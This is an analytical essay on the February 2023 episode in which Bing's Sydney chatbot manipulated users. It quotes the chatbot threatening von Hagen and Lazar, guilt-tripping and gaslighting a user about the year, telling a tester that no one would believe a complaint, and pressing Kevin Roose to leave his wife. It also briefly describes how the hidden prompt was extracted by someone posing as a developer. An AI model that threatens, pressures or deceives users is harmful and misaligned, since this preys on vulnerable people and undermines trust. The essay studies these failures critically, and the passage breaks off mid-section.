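# Bing's Sydney as a case of emotional manipulation: the critics' reading and the evidence for it

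## Bing's chatbot Sydney and the two readings of it

Sydney was Microsoft's internal code name for the chat mode of its search engine, Bing. It is also the usual name for the persona, or character, that the chat mode presented to early users in February 2023. Microsoft built the chatbot on a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and offered it as a better way to search the web. Within days of the release, testers were publishing conversations in which the chatbot's messages insulted them, threatened them or declared love for them. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft tightly limited the length of conversations, which made the persona much harder to reach.

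People still disagree about what the episode showed. Many commentators took it as an early sign of AI systems that might one day escape human control. Others saw a more immediate problem in a commercial product that had manipulated people's emotions, and thought some of its future users would be easier to hurt than the journalists who wrote about it.

### How a language model becomes a chatbot

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing, adjusting the model's internal numbers after each guess so that the right word becomes a little more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text in almost any voice, including a contract or a lovers' quarrel, but it makes a poor assistant and may well follow a question with more questions. Developers then narrow this range through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in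 which people rate or compare the model's answers and further training makes the kinds of answer they preferred more likely. For ChatGPT, the software developer Willison (2023) writes in *Bing*, OpenAI's trainers held vast numbers of conversations with the bot and picked out the best responses.

The company that releases the chatbot then adds written instructions, which users do not normally see and which Microsoft calls the metaprompt. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), an account of the product's safeguards, each time a user sends a message, the system passes the model that message, the recent conversation, the metaprompt and the top search results. An hour of talk about secret desires therefore gives the model a good deal of text on that subject to continue.

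A week after the launch, Willison suspected that Microsoft had skipped the human-rating stage and relied on the metaprompt to keep the model in character. He was guessing from outside the company. Users had already got the chatbot to reveal the metaprompt, which included a line calling for responses that were "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging".

### From the tests in India to the conversation limits

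Microsoft had been testing a chat feature under the Sydney name since late 2020, when it began trials of earlier models in India, according to a company statement quoted in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023). On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude. She wrote that when she warned the chatbot she would report it, it replied with the words Mollman used as his title. His magazine, Fortune, could not confirm that the exchange was genuine, though it resembles what testers encountered the following February. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that another user on the forum wanted the bot removed or fixed, and that the customer service representative did not seem to know which product they meant. The forum has since gone offline,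 but *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) links to an archived copy of the thread.

How much Microsoft knew is less clear. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of its advertising and web services, tweeted in February 2023 that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Roose (2024) reported an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 inside Bing in India without the approval of a safety board that the two companies ran together. Microsoft denied this, but after the article appeared it confirmed that a small trial had mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. The Wall Street Journal also reported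 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" responses before the launch, according to a summary in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*.

A few forum posts are weak evidence, and nobody has established whether the November complaint concerned the early GPT-4 or an older model. But that complaint, about a chatbot belittling a user, was on Microsoft's own website for about eleven weeks before the release.

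Microsoft released the chatbot on 7 February 2023 as a limited preview on desktop computers, with a waiting list for everyone else, and planned to extend the preview to millions of people within weeks (Microsoft, 2023). The company described the model only as next-generation and more powerful than ChatGPT, and did not confirm that it was GPT-4 until mid-March (Fortune, 2023).

Reports of odd behaviour followed almost at once. By 15 February Willison had collected examples. In one, the chatbot argued with a user about what year it was and demanded an apology. In another, it told a student who had published its leaked instructions that its own rules were more important than not harming him. It also repeatedly insulted the appearance of Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, according to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023).

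Sydney became famous through a two-hour conversation with the New York Times technology columnist Roose on the evening of 14 February. *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), published on 16 February, describes how the chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. The newspaper also published the transcript. Roose acknowledged that he had pushed the chatbot out of its "comfort zone" to test the limits of what it would produce, for example by asking it to describe a hidden, darker self. But he had not asked for the declarations of love, and they continued after he tried to change the subject.

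Microsoft limited chats the next day, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* update on chat set a maximum of five turns per session and fifty per day, a turn being one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new conversation, and the earlier one was removed from the model's input. The chatbot also began to end the conversation when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney. Many users disliked the limits, and Microsoft soon raised them to six turns per session and sixty per day and planned to allow a hundred a day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*.

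### Microsoft's explanation, and who was using the product

Microsoft had already explained the problem when the column appeared. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of testing that Fortune (2023) dates to Wednesday 15 February, Microsoft traced the trouble to sessions of fifteen or more questions and gave two causes. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The model also sometimes reflected the tone of the person writing to it, which could lead to "a style we didn't intend". Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting, so most users would never run into it. By April the company was calling the problem "conversational drift".

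This is a plausible partial explanation. It fits the way the system feeds the conversation back into the model, and it fits Roose's two-hour conversation. But the threatening reply to the student, as Willison reproduced it, begins with "Hello, this is Bing", a greeting that the leaked instructions reserved for the start of a conversation. If the chatbot was following that instruction, the threat did not follow a long session. Confusion also does not explain why the chatbot drifted towards declarations of love and threats rather than, for instance, gibberish. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he did not know why the chatbot had declared its love, only that models move further from reality the further a user leads them that way.

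Microsoft also reported that 71 percent of the first week's feedback on the AI-powered answers was a thumbs up. *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps*, a Microsoft post from about a week later, ties this figure to "search and answers". It therefore measures whether people liked what they got when they looked something up, rather than what they thought of the chatbot as a whole. Even a rating of the chat itself would have been a poor test for manipulation, since a user charmed by the chatbot might well have given it a thumbs up.

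Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, said in a story carried by WHYY that the disturbing conversations were "literally a handful of examples" among what were by then a million testers. He may have been right that they were rare, but the published conversations give only a minimum number. When Microsoft introduced the limits, it said about 1 percent of conversations had fifty or more messages. If a million testers had held just one conversation each, about ten thousand would have been that long, and hardly any of those reached a newspaper.

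When Roose wrote his column, he described the testers as a small group. They had come through a waiting list or had early access as journalists. About two weeks after the launch, Microsoft had admitted more than a million testers in 169 countries, but the wait did not shrink to almost nothing until mid-March. Teenagers could join, but children whose accounts needed parental consent (those under 13 in the United States) could not.

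Most of the people who produced the record of Sydney were curious adults who knew they were trying an experimental AI product, and several were looking for its breaking points. This skews the evidence in opposite directions. Published conversations contain far more provocation than ordinary ones, which makes the chatbot look worse than most users would have found it. They also include almost no users who were lonely, very young or unwell, or who believed what the chatbot wrote and saw nothing to report.

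### The two readings and the distraction claim

On the *manipulation reading*, the main lesson of Sydney is that a product already released to the public emotionally manipulated people, steering them by playing on guilt, love, fear or loneliness instead of giving them reasons. This is most dangerous for vulnerable users, whose age, illness, isolation or distress makes them easier to harm, and it can harm them even if no machine escapes human control.

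On the *catastrophe reading*, the episode was an early sign of AI systems that could one day escape control and cause disaster, even human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects (an existential risk). Proponents of this reading focus on misalignment, meaning that the system did not do what its makers intended. They argue that a leading company released a chatbot whose behaviour it had not foreseen and could not fully explain, and that later systems will be able to do much more than write messages.

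The *distraction claim* is that the catastrophe reading drew public attention away from present harms such as manipulation. It is separate from the manipulation reading, since a person can think Sydney was mainly a case of manipulation and still doubt that worry about catastrophe distracted the public from that problem.

The two readings are compatible, and Roose expressed both in the most famous document of the episode. He worried that the technology would learn to influence people, "sometimes persuading them to act in destructive and harmful ways", and in the same sentence that it might eventually carry out dangerous acts of its own. Willison (2024), in *Notes from Bing Chat*, introduced a talk about those weeks as "Our First Encounter With Manipulative AI".

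The two readings differ in how much Sydney's limits matter. Roose pointed out that the chatbot could not hack a computer or spread propaganda and could only produce text about doing so. The catastrophe reading therefore depends on a further argument about future systems. The manipulation reading does not, because this kind of harm requires only text, but it does need evidence that such text influences people and harms some of them.

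### Why people answer a chatbot as if it were a person

Anthropomorphism means attributing human feelings, motives or a mind to something that is not human. A famous early case involving computers was ELIZA, a program published in 1966 by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by finding keywords in what the user typed and turning the sentence into a question. If the user mentioned their mother, for example, it would ask to hear more about the family. The program did not understand any of this. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it so that she could continue in private. People's readiness to see a mind in a simple chatbot is now called the *ELIZA effect*.

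Sydney was far more fluent than ELIZA, and two reporters' accounts suggest that knowing how it worked gave less protection from being disturbed by it than one might expect. Roose had tested half a dozen chatbots, knew that they predict words, and did not think that Sydney was sentient, but he still had trouble sleeping after talking to it. O'Brien, the Associated Press reporter, said that you could "intellectualize the basics of how it works" and still be deeply unsettled. Both accounts are anecdotes from people with a story to write, and they show distress rather than persuasion, since Roose still believed that he was happily married.

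Emotional exchanges like Sydney's were unexpected in Bing, which Microsoft was selling as a search engine. They are openly invited by companion chatbots, which people use as a friend, partner or confidant; Replika, Chai and Character.AI are the best known. Microsoft's first-week post did note that people were also using the chat for "social entertainment", and welcomed this as a use the company had not fully envisioned. Microsoft lost little by limiting chats to five turns as a remedy, because five were enough for the great majority of people who came to Bing with a question. The same limit on a companion chatbot would take away most of what its users come for.

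## What the transcripts show Sydney doing to users

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as manipulation by an AI system, so whether Sydney manipulated users depends partly on the definition. A month after the episode, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sorted the existing definitions by four features in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

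### Four dimensions of manipulation

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training or lower the error that training tries to reduce. A recommender system, for example, may get more reward when viewers become easier to predict. A system has *intent*, a narrower concept, if its behaviour makes sense as the result of planning how that behaviour will affect an objective. Carroll and colleagues say they are not attributing a mind to the system. They want to distinguish a consistent pattern from a manipulative sentence that occurs by chance.

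*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their beliefs, preferences or behaviour. It separates manipulation from persuasion, where the person knows about the influence and willingly goes along with it, and from coercion, where they know about it and do not agree. *Harm* is often the hardest to establish. One proposal counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off overall without it, which requires working out what would otherwise have happened.

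The paper does not combine the four into a single test, and each causes problems. For instance, a definition that leaves out intent includes accidents, but one that requires intent depends on someone measuring it. Other researchers often make covertness central. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is hidden from them. But *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) warns that covertness is only a proxy and sometimes misleads, and this seems especially likely with emotional manipulation. A parent who says "after all I've done for you" is hiding very little. Carroll and colleagues also mention a philosophical account that treats manipulation as a kind of pressure, which can be visible.

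Under any of these definitions, a message's wording and likely effect on the reader can make it a threat or a guilt trip, whether or not the system that produced it has feelings.

### Discouraging a user from seeking help

The earliest of the five best-known exchanges led to the forum complaint of November 2022, which the tester in India posted under the name Deepa Gupta. Gupta did a good deal to provoke the chatbot. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* reports that the trouble began when Gupta told the chatbot that Sophia, a humanoid robot, was superior to it. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* adds that Gupta grew more aggressive, swearing at the chatbot and threatening to expose it.

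When Gupta mentioned reporting it, the chatbot replied that this was useless because "No one will listen to you or believe you", and that Gupta was "alone and powerless", according to the post Mollman quotes. When Gupta suggested sharing screenshots, it replied, "You are either delusional or paranoid." In another passage, which Willison highlighted, the chatbot refused all feedback, saying it was "perfect and superior".

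Telling a user that nobody will help can do more damage than an insult, since a person who believes it stops looking for help. It also fits the definitions that require covertness better than most of what Sydney wrote, because it could work only by getting the user to believe something false. Gupta could report the chatbot, and did. Microsoft at first overlooked the complaint, so Sydney's reply was, by accident, close to true for a while.

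The exchange remains unconfirmed, and Microsoft did not comment when Fortune asked about it. The AI researcher Gary Marcus also suspected a hoax until he found the original on Microsoft's website, along with a similar complaint from 5 December 2022. In *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, he says the second post anticipated the "gaslighting and passive-aggressive emoticons" that later became familiar. The dates are the best argument that the posts are real, because anyone inventing them would have had to guess the style that made Sydney notorious before the public release.

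### Denial and guilt in the quarrel over a film

*Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) reports that a Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked the chatbot when the new Avatar film was playing in Blackpool, England. The chatbot replied that the film was not out yet because its release date, 16 December 2022, was in the future, but the same message gave the current date as 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out the contradiction, the chatbot insisted that the year was 2022. It suggested that the user's phone, which showed 2023, was faulty or had a virus.

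People quickly called this gaslighting, which means getting someone to doubt their own memory or perception. The error is explained by the model's knowledge cutoff, which the leaked instructions put at some point in 2021, before the film came out. Deception, as Carroll and colleagues describe it, requires an intention to create a belief that the deceiver thinks is false, and nothing in the exchange points to such an intention. But the distinction between error and deception would not have helped a user who was already confused about the date, for example because of dementia.

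The chatbot's attempts to make the user feel guilty are harder to explain as a mistake about the date. It wrote that the user was wasting its time, had lost its "trust and respect", and had "not been a good user". When the user protested that they had meant well throughout, it replied by accusing them of trying to deceive it. Finally, it said the user could apologise, stop arguing, or end the conversation and come back "with a better attitude".

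Willison noticed that Bing had supplied buttons for the first two options, so the user could admit being wrong and apologize with one click. Such buttons were standard, because the leaked instructions required the chatbot to suggest short next messages for the user after every reply.

The user noticed the pressure and asked why the chatbot sounded aggressive, and it replied that it was being "assertive". The exchange therefore fits a definition of manipulation based on pressure much better than one based on covertness. It also counts against the view that Sydney became hostile only when people were trying to make it misbehave, since this user had only corrected the year.

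When Pringle asked about the exchange, Microsoft's spokesperson said that the system might make mistakes during the preview. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, had also first treated the exchange as another factual error. After spending a day with the chatbot, he decided that the focus on facts was "missing the point".

### Threats against von Hagen and Lazar

Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, obtained the chatbot's hidden instructions by telling it he was a developer at OpenAI, and published them on Twitter. Five days later he asked it for its honest opinion of him. It searched the web for his name, found what he had done, and called him a potential threat. In the version Willison reproduced, von Hagen had also asked whether protecting its rules or not harming him mattered more to it. The question made it choose, and it gave the now famous answer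 that its rules were more important. But it ended with an unprompted warning that it would report him "to the authorities" if he tried to hack it again.

Published versions of the chatbot's response to von Hagen differ. In TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter*, the chatbot calls him a threat to its "integrity and confidentiality". In Tech Newsday's *Bing chatbot threatens user*, it calls him a threat to its "security and privacy" and warns him of "legal consequences". Von Hagen evidently got much the same response more than once. A reporter for Tom's Hardware also got a similar response. When the reporter asked the chatbot who had harmed it, it named von Hagen and Kevin Liu, a Stanford student who had also exposed its weaknesses.

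Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, received a blunter threat. In a screen recording quoted by TIME, the chatbot told him, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", and said it could also expose and ruin him. It then deleted the message. Lazar, who posted the recording as @sethlazar (2023), wrote that in another exchange it had threatened to kill him for exposing its plans to Kevin Roose. He does not say in his posts what he had typed beforehand. The mention of plans suggests that some sort of story was already under way, so these threats are weaker evidence of what the chatbot did unprompted than the Avatar quarrel is.

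A threat is normally coercion rather than manipulation. It openly leaves the target only one acceptable choice, and the target may be reasoning well in giving in. But this assumes that the threat could be carried out. According to the leaked instructions, Sydney's action was "limited to the chatbox", which would mean that it could not call the police or hack anyone's accounts. An empty threat works only if the target is mistaken about what the threatener can do, which makes it closer to manipulation.

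Von Hagen rightly told the chatbot that it was bluffing, which it denied. TIME reports that he did not feel personally at risk, because the tool's abilities were limited. But the chatbot had just listed his university, a group he had co-founded and the number of his Twitter followers, all correctly as far as anyone has reported. A user who did not know how it worked might reasonably have wondered what else it could do with the information.

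### The order of events in the Roose conversation

The New York Times conversation, reproduced at length with commentary in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023), shows Roose prompting the chatbot many times but never asking it to break up his marriage. Commentators have sometimes described the conversation as though the chatbot had started everything. According to RealClearBooks' *Navigating the AI Apocalypse as a Sane Person* (2023), the AI tried to break up the marriage "without any prompting to do so".

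Roose began by asking about the chatbot's code name and rules, then about what caused it stress. He then asked it to describe, "as unfiltered as possible", its shadow self, the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of the personality that people repress. The chatbot gave a disclaimer ("this is not the real me"), then listed wishes to be free, powerful and alive. Roose praised it for being honest and vulnerable and told it to keep going. He asked what destructive acts might satisfy this shadow self, and when a safety filter deleted the answer, he asked again as a hypothetical. The new list included manipulating users into doing things that were "illegal, immoral, or dangerous".

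In this part of the conversation, most of the emotional pressure came from Roose. When the chatbot asked to drop the subject, he asked it "as a friend" to continue, and it called him "pushy and manipulative". He apologised and asked whether they could be friends. Later the chatbot invented engineers who would not tell it their real names, and Roose agreed that this was unfair and asked how it felt. By the time he wrote that he trusted and liked it, the exchange read like two people growing close. The chatbot asked if it could tell him a secret. Roose asked for something it had never told anyone, and after some build-up it wrote that it was not Bing but Sydney, "and I'm in love with you".

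The reporter had asked for a secret and spent an hour encouraging intimacy, but he had not asked for love. He did not reject it at once, either. He asked why the chatbot loved him and whether it declared its love to a lot of people, which are natural questions for a reporter but kept the subject going. His objections gradually grew firmer. He said that he did not really believe it, then that the whole thing was "pretty weird", and then that part of him suspected the chatbot of manipulating him by *love-bombing*, which means overwhelming someone with affection to gain influence over them. The chatbot denied having any motive but love and proposed the term "love-learning" instead.

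From then on Roose tried five times to move the conversation elsewhere.

| What Roose asked for | What the reply did |
|---|---|
| Its feelings about its new job in a search engine | Professed to hate the job and to care only about him |
| A change of topic, because he was uncomfortable | Apologised, agreed, and proposed talking about love |
| Films | Chose romantic films, to watch with him |
| Programming languages | Described Python, C++ and Java, then turned to "the language of love" |
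| Search mode, and help with buying a rake | Gave ordinary shopping advice, with no mention of love |

The attack on his marriage came between the second attempt and the third. Roose mentioned that he was married, and the chatbot replied, "You're married, but you don't love your spouse." He answered that they were happy and had just had a lovely Valentine's Day dinner. The chatbot called the dinner boring and told him that he was in love with Sydney. When he promised that he was not, the chatbot argued that he must be because he could not stop talking to it, reasoning that made every message he sent, including a refusal, evidence of love.

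Of Sydney's fifteen replies from the declaration of love to the answer about programming languages, fourteen end with the same words: "Do you believe me? Do you trust me? Do you like me?" This repetition is easy to miss in the excerpts that newspapers printed. Sydney repeatedly asked the user for reassurance, and a polite person finds such requests awkward to ignore.

The chatbot pressured Roose through his affections, without giving him anything that deserves to be called a reason, and continued after he objected. That is emotional manipulation in the ordinary sense of the phrase, though the attempt failed. It was not covert in any simple sense, since Roose named the tactic during the conversation, and it was not coercion, since he could have closed the window, as he later acknowledged. The chatbot's statements about his marriage also denied a fact, and this denial was stranger than the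 one in the quarrel over the year, because the chatbot had no information about his wife. It could have sent the same sentences to any married person, including one whose marriage was in trouble.

Roose's request about the rake complicates the picture a little. Sydney switched to search mode as soon as he asked, so a user who thought to ask had a way out. Sydney declared its love again at the end only after it told Roose he was free to talk about something else and he answered that he did not want to, "but i get the feeling you do".

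### The role-play objection

In a commentary for the blog of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of things that have gone wrong with AI, McGregor reads the conversation as improvised theatre. Improvisers follow the rule of "Yes, and", accepting whatever premise a partner introduces and adding to it. A chatbot does something similar when it extends the text in front of it in a likely direction. Microsoft's hidden instructions set the scene, and Roose's messages then changed the character into what McGregor calls "Sydney noir". This reading can also explain the deleted messages. If the filter's stock refusals went into the conversation history, the model would have continued in a similar vein for a while, until further questions from Roose outweighed them. On this view, Sydney was playing a role and had no intention of seducing Roose.

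This accounts well for the shadow self, a role the chatbot played after Roose suggested it. It also accounts for much of the exchange with von Hagen, who presented the chatbot as a machine choosing between its rules and a human being. One reader made a similar point under von Hagen's post, *Sydney (aka Bing) found out I tweeted her rules and is pissed*, calling the chatbot's replies pattern-matching to science fiction.

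The Avatar quarrel fits the improvisation theory less well. An improviser whose partner says the year is 2023 accepts it, but the chatbot denied it for most of the conversation. McGregor would presumably answer that the chatbot was continuing a different kind of text, such as a forum argument. He does hold that every reply to Roose can be explained by the hidden rules, the earlier messages or the statistics of human writing on the internet. But those three together could explain almost any output, so the fact that they explain this one is weak evidence for the theory.

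Roose's attempts to change the subject are even harder to explain as improvisation. A good improviser would accept "Can we talk about films?" as a new premise. McGregor answers that the chatbot was primed to get stuck, because declarations of love are common online and much of the conversation already pointed that way. That is plausible, but it makes matters worse for the user. A reluctant married man and an insistent admirer are stock characters, so each of Roose's objections could serve as his next line in the scene. In a theatre, an actor who wants to stop can step out of character, and their partner will notice. Roose wasn't in character when he wrote that he was uncomfortable, but for most of an hour the chatbot kept using his discomfort as material for the scene.

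If Sydney was role-playing, it may have had no intent to manipulate, and the transcripts do little to settle this. Carroll and colleagues suggest that one sign of intent is whether a system adapts its behaviour to keep or increase its influence over a person. Some replies seem to fit, such as when the chatbot worked love into a discussion of films. But it dropped love completely when discussing the rake, which would be odd if it were trying to win the user over. The repeated closing questions might be persistence, or the model might only have been copying its own earlier text. Telling these apart would require rerunning the conversation many times with small changes, or looking inside the model.

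Calling Sydney's behaviour manipulation does not require showing intent, and Carroll and colleagues point to laws that don't require it either. In Britain a trader can commit market manipulation without intending to, while in the United States intent is part of the offence. But most American rules against deceptive trade practices do not require intent, although courts still treat it as important evidence. Carroll and colleagues also cite Marcia Baron's argument that a manipulator need only be pursuing some aim and be reckless about the means. If recklessness is enough, the question becomes whether Microsoft, which did have aims, was reckless. McGregor also focuses on the company. He advises people to treat a chatbot's output as the intentional result of whichever company is responsible for moderating it, and thinks the greatest danger lies in assigning responsibility to the chatbot.

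The leaked instructions, which give some idea of the design, called for engaging responses. Nearly all their safety rules dealt with user requests, such as requests for harmful content, copyrighted text or offensive jokes. An unrequested declaration of love broke the general instruction to stay on topic, but no rule in the safety section covered emotional pressure that the chatbot itself started.

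Training may also have contributed. The simplest route to manipulation that Carroll and colleagues describe is imitation. The novels and internet posts from which a model learns contain plenty of manipulative people, and a model lowers its error by predicting such passages well. This rewards writing like a manipulator, which is different from rewarding attempts to change what a reader does. Training on human ratings could reward those attempts too, because a system may learn to win approval by whatever means work. Carroll and colleagues give emojis that play on emotions as a possible example, and every paragraph of Sydney's declaration of love ended with an emoji. But in February 2023 outsiders could only guess whether human ratings had shaped Sydney's style.

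### How far transcripts can go as evidence

Five exchanges cannot establish how often Sydney behaved this way, and the public has never had a random sample of Bing conversations. The second forum complaint and the Tom's Hardware reporter's results suggest that the behaviour was not a one-off, but they do not show whether one user in fifty encountered it or one in fifty thousand.

The quality of the records varies too. The New York Times published the Roose transcript, but the messages that the filter deleted, including one about a deadly virus and stolen nuclear codes, survive only as summaries in brackets. Lazar recorded his screen. The Avatar quarrel rests on screenshots, which Willison judged genuine because they resembled other examples and the user's comment history looked like a real person's. The resemblance was good evidence in mid-February, but it would have been weaker a month later,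 when anybody could imitate the style.

As far as anyone knows, none of the five users gave in to the pressure. But a tester who believed nobody would listen would not have posted on the forum.

Researchers now have better ways to look for an effect. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, for example, measures manipulation by belief shift, the change in what people believe over a conversation. Nobody took such measurements from Sydney's users. The clearest recorded sign of harm among these five is that Roose had trouble sleeping.

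## The critics who saw manipulation

As far as anyone knows, Sydney did no lasting harm to any user in February 2023. Daring Fireball's *Bing, the Most Exciting Product in Tech* (2023), a post on a widely read technology blog, said at the time that Microsoft had clearly marked the product as a beta. It also said that neither the strange chats nor the wrong answers seemed to have hurt anybody, though the author added, "But I don't know."

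The critics who saw manipulation could not cite an injured user either. They wrote about what would happen when other people used such a chatbot, and were concerned for four reasons: some users would be much easier to hurt than the testers, Microsoft had designed the product badly, companies would use similar chatbots to sell things, and people are too quick to see a person in a machine. Most critics gave more than one of these reasons.

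### Roose's own worry

Roose came away worried about AI models' influence on users, though people usually remember his column for the declaration of love and the talk of nuclear codes. He now thought this influence was a bigger problem than factual errors. His other fear, which he qualified with "perhaps," was that models might one day act dangerously themselves.

So Roose, in the most famous account of Sydney, put manipulation first and was more tentative about catastrophe. But he made only part of the critics' case. Both of his fears were about what models would learn to do later, and he did not claim that Sydney's attempts to persuade him had worked. He also didn't discuss users who were lonely, ill or very young, though other writers did within days.

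### Users who were easier to hurt than the testers

In *Worse than wrong, Microsoft's 'Sydney' is too convincing*, a Bloomberg column from mid-February 2023, Parmy Olson wrote that the real risks of the new Bing went beyond wrong information. She said the chatbot could "emotionally manipulate" people in harmful ways, a claim she admitted would have seemed crazy a year earlier. Her main source was Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who had co-led Google's AI ethics team. Mitchell said people could now see how a chatbot might persuasively urge someone to take their own life, drink bleach to cure covid, leave their husband or hurt somebody else. From that, she said, they could work out how such messages might affect children and adults who were unstable or "easily persuaded".

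Only one of Mitchell's four examples, the one about leaving a husband, resembles anything in the well-known Sydney transcripts. The others are guesses about what the same kind of system could produce for a different user. They are reasonable, given how readily the chatbot's tone followed the conversation, but in February 2023 nobody had shown that Bing would do these things.

Olson also responded to Microsoft's assurance that most people would never run into the problem. She wrote that vulnerable users might spend just as much time as researchers sending the chatbot curious prompts. Microsoft had blamed long sessions, and someone with nobody else to talk to may well stay for two hours, when a person shopping for a rake would leave after five minutes.

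L. M. Sacasas gave the clearest forecast of harm to such users in *The Prompt Box is a Minefield*, published on 17 February in The Convivial Society, his newsletter about technology and culture. He said he had no professional expertise in mental health, only the experience of loving people with severe depression and anxiety. He wrote that very little can tip someone in that state into hopelessness. He was "deeply unsettled" by the thought that Sydney or a similar chatbot could reinforce such a person's darkest ideas, or goad someone already inclined to violence, which it could do without any motive.

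Sacasas feared a chatbot that would go along with whatever a troubled person brought to it. In most of the famous exchanges, Sydney instead contradicted people, telling one user that the year was 2022 and Roose that his marriage was unhappy. The first hour of the Roose conversation is closer to what Sacasas feared, because Sydney's answers about its shadow self grew darker with each encouraging question.

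Later research has given more support to his version. *Technological folie à deux*, a review of chatbots and mental health, lists sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree) among the chatbot behaviours that can feed a user's distorted beliefs. It concludes only that people with existing mental health conditions "may face increased risks", especially if they are isolated or have trouble testing their beliefs against reality. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a 2026 review of press reports, warns that its descriptions of emotional dependence come from journalists and families rather than validated measures. The argument about vulnerable users has held up fairly well since 2023, but Sydney is not an especially good example of what went wrong.

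### A search engine that took offence

Adi Robertson's February 2023 article for The Verge, *AI search engines are not your friends*, treated the same behaviour as a design fault. Robertson found most of it hilarious, but the chatbot had also called a Verge colleague, James Vincent, "biased and unfair" after he wrote about its errors. Robertson concluded that Microsoft had built a product that manipulated people's emotions specifically to deflect criticism.

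The argument is that most people dislike being unkind, so they soften their criticism when the other party seems hurt. That habit makes sense with people, but users of a new technology ought to be looking for its faults. Robertson compared testing Bing to finding out how many lines an Excel spreadsheet can hold before the program freezes. Nobody would accept a version of Excel that became upset when a user approached the limit.

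Robertson also compared the guilt trips to *self-preferencing*, in which a technology company uses its own platform to favour its own products. A search engine that attacks a journalist who criticised it is rather like Google adding a note under every unfavourable article saying it is untrue. This complaint is more specific than the complaint that Sydney was creepy, and it applies even if no user is distressed, because people rely on a search engine to show them information its owner would prefer them not to know.

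The complaint is also limited to search. Robertson had no objection to being gaslit by a video game character and did not think Microsoft had intended these particular replies. Robertson faulted Microsoft for giving a search engine a personality and first-person language, which "opens the door" to manipulation, and then not guarding against it.

Benj Edwards, a reporter at Ars Technica, blamed the way companies present such a product. According to Willison, Edwards tweeted on 16 February that it was "deeply manipulative" to give people the impression that Bing Chat had feelings like a human, and has since deleted the tweet. By this standard, even a kind and harmless reply could be manipulative if it suggested an inner life. The standard is also awkward for journalists. Two days before the tweet, Edwards (2023) wrote in *AI-powered Bing Chat loses its mind when fed Ars Technica article* that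 the chatbot was "appearing frustrated, sad, and questioning its existence" when testers tried to make it misbehave. He qualified the description with "appearing", but the headline has no such qualification.

A month later Carissa Véliz (2023), a philosopher at Oxford, made a more exact proposal in *Chatbots shouldn't use emojis*, published in Nature. She argued that people respond instinctively to anything that looks like a face, so an emoji from a chatbot can produce empathy for something that feels nothing. She cited an experiment in which people paid more for tea and coffee under an honour system when a photograph of a pair of eyes was on display, and suggested that an AI might likewise shame someone into buying an expensive product. The experiment does show that a picture can change behaviour, but the picture made people more honest, which is weak evidence that an emoji could make them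 spend money they would rather keep.

Olson's better evidence was that companies could already control a chatbot's emotional style. Bing stopped responding to questions about its feelings after Roose's article appeared, and ChatGPT did not use emojis spontaneously. Sydney's style was therefore not an unavoidable result of using a language model, but this does not show that Microsoft chose it beforehand. Olson guessed that the company had made the model more erratic by adjusting it to be friendlier than ChatGPT, but Microsoft had not answered her more specific questions about the model.

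Ben Thompson's account in Stratechery suggests that a company could sometimes gain from a chatbot that insults its customers. After he called Sydney a girl and refused to apologise, the chatbot told him that he was not a good person and that it was going to forget him. Thompson called this "an incredible experience". He was disappointed whenever the chatbot stopped to search the web, and he had been talking to it for about two hours, which a company that judged its product by time spent would have counted as a success.

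### Persuasion on behalf of advertisers

The commercial argument concerns the purpose of Sydney's successors more than Sydney itself. Portside's *Is Fear of AI Really Fear of Capitalism?* reproduces a column that Ezra Klein wrote for the New York Times in late February 2023. Klein found the Roose conversation less eerie than other people did. In his view, Roose had wanted something strange, and the system, trained on countless stories about strange machines, had given it to him. Klein wrote that one could call this a chatbot going rogue or "Sydney understanding Roose perfectly".

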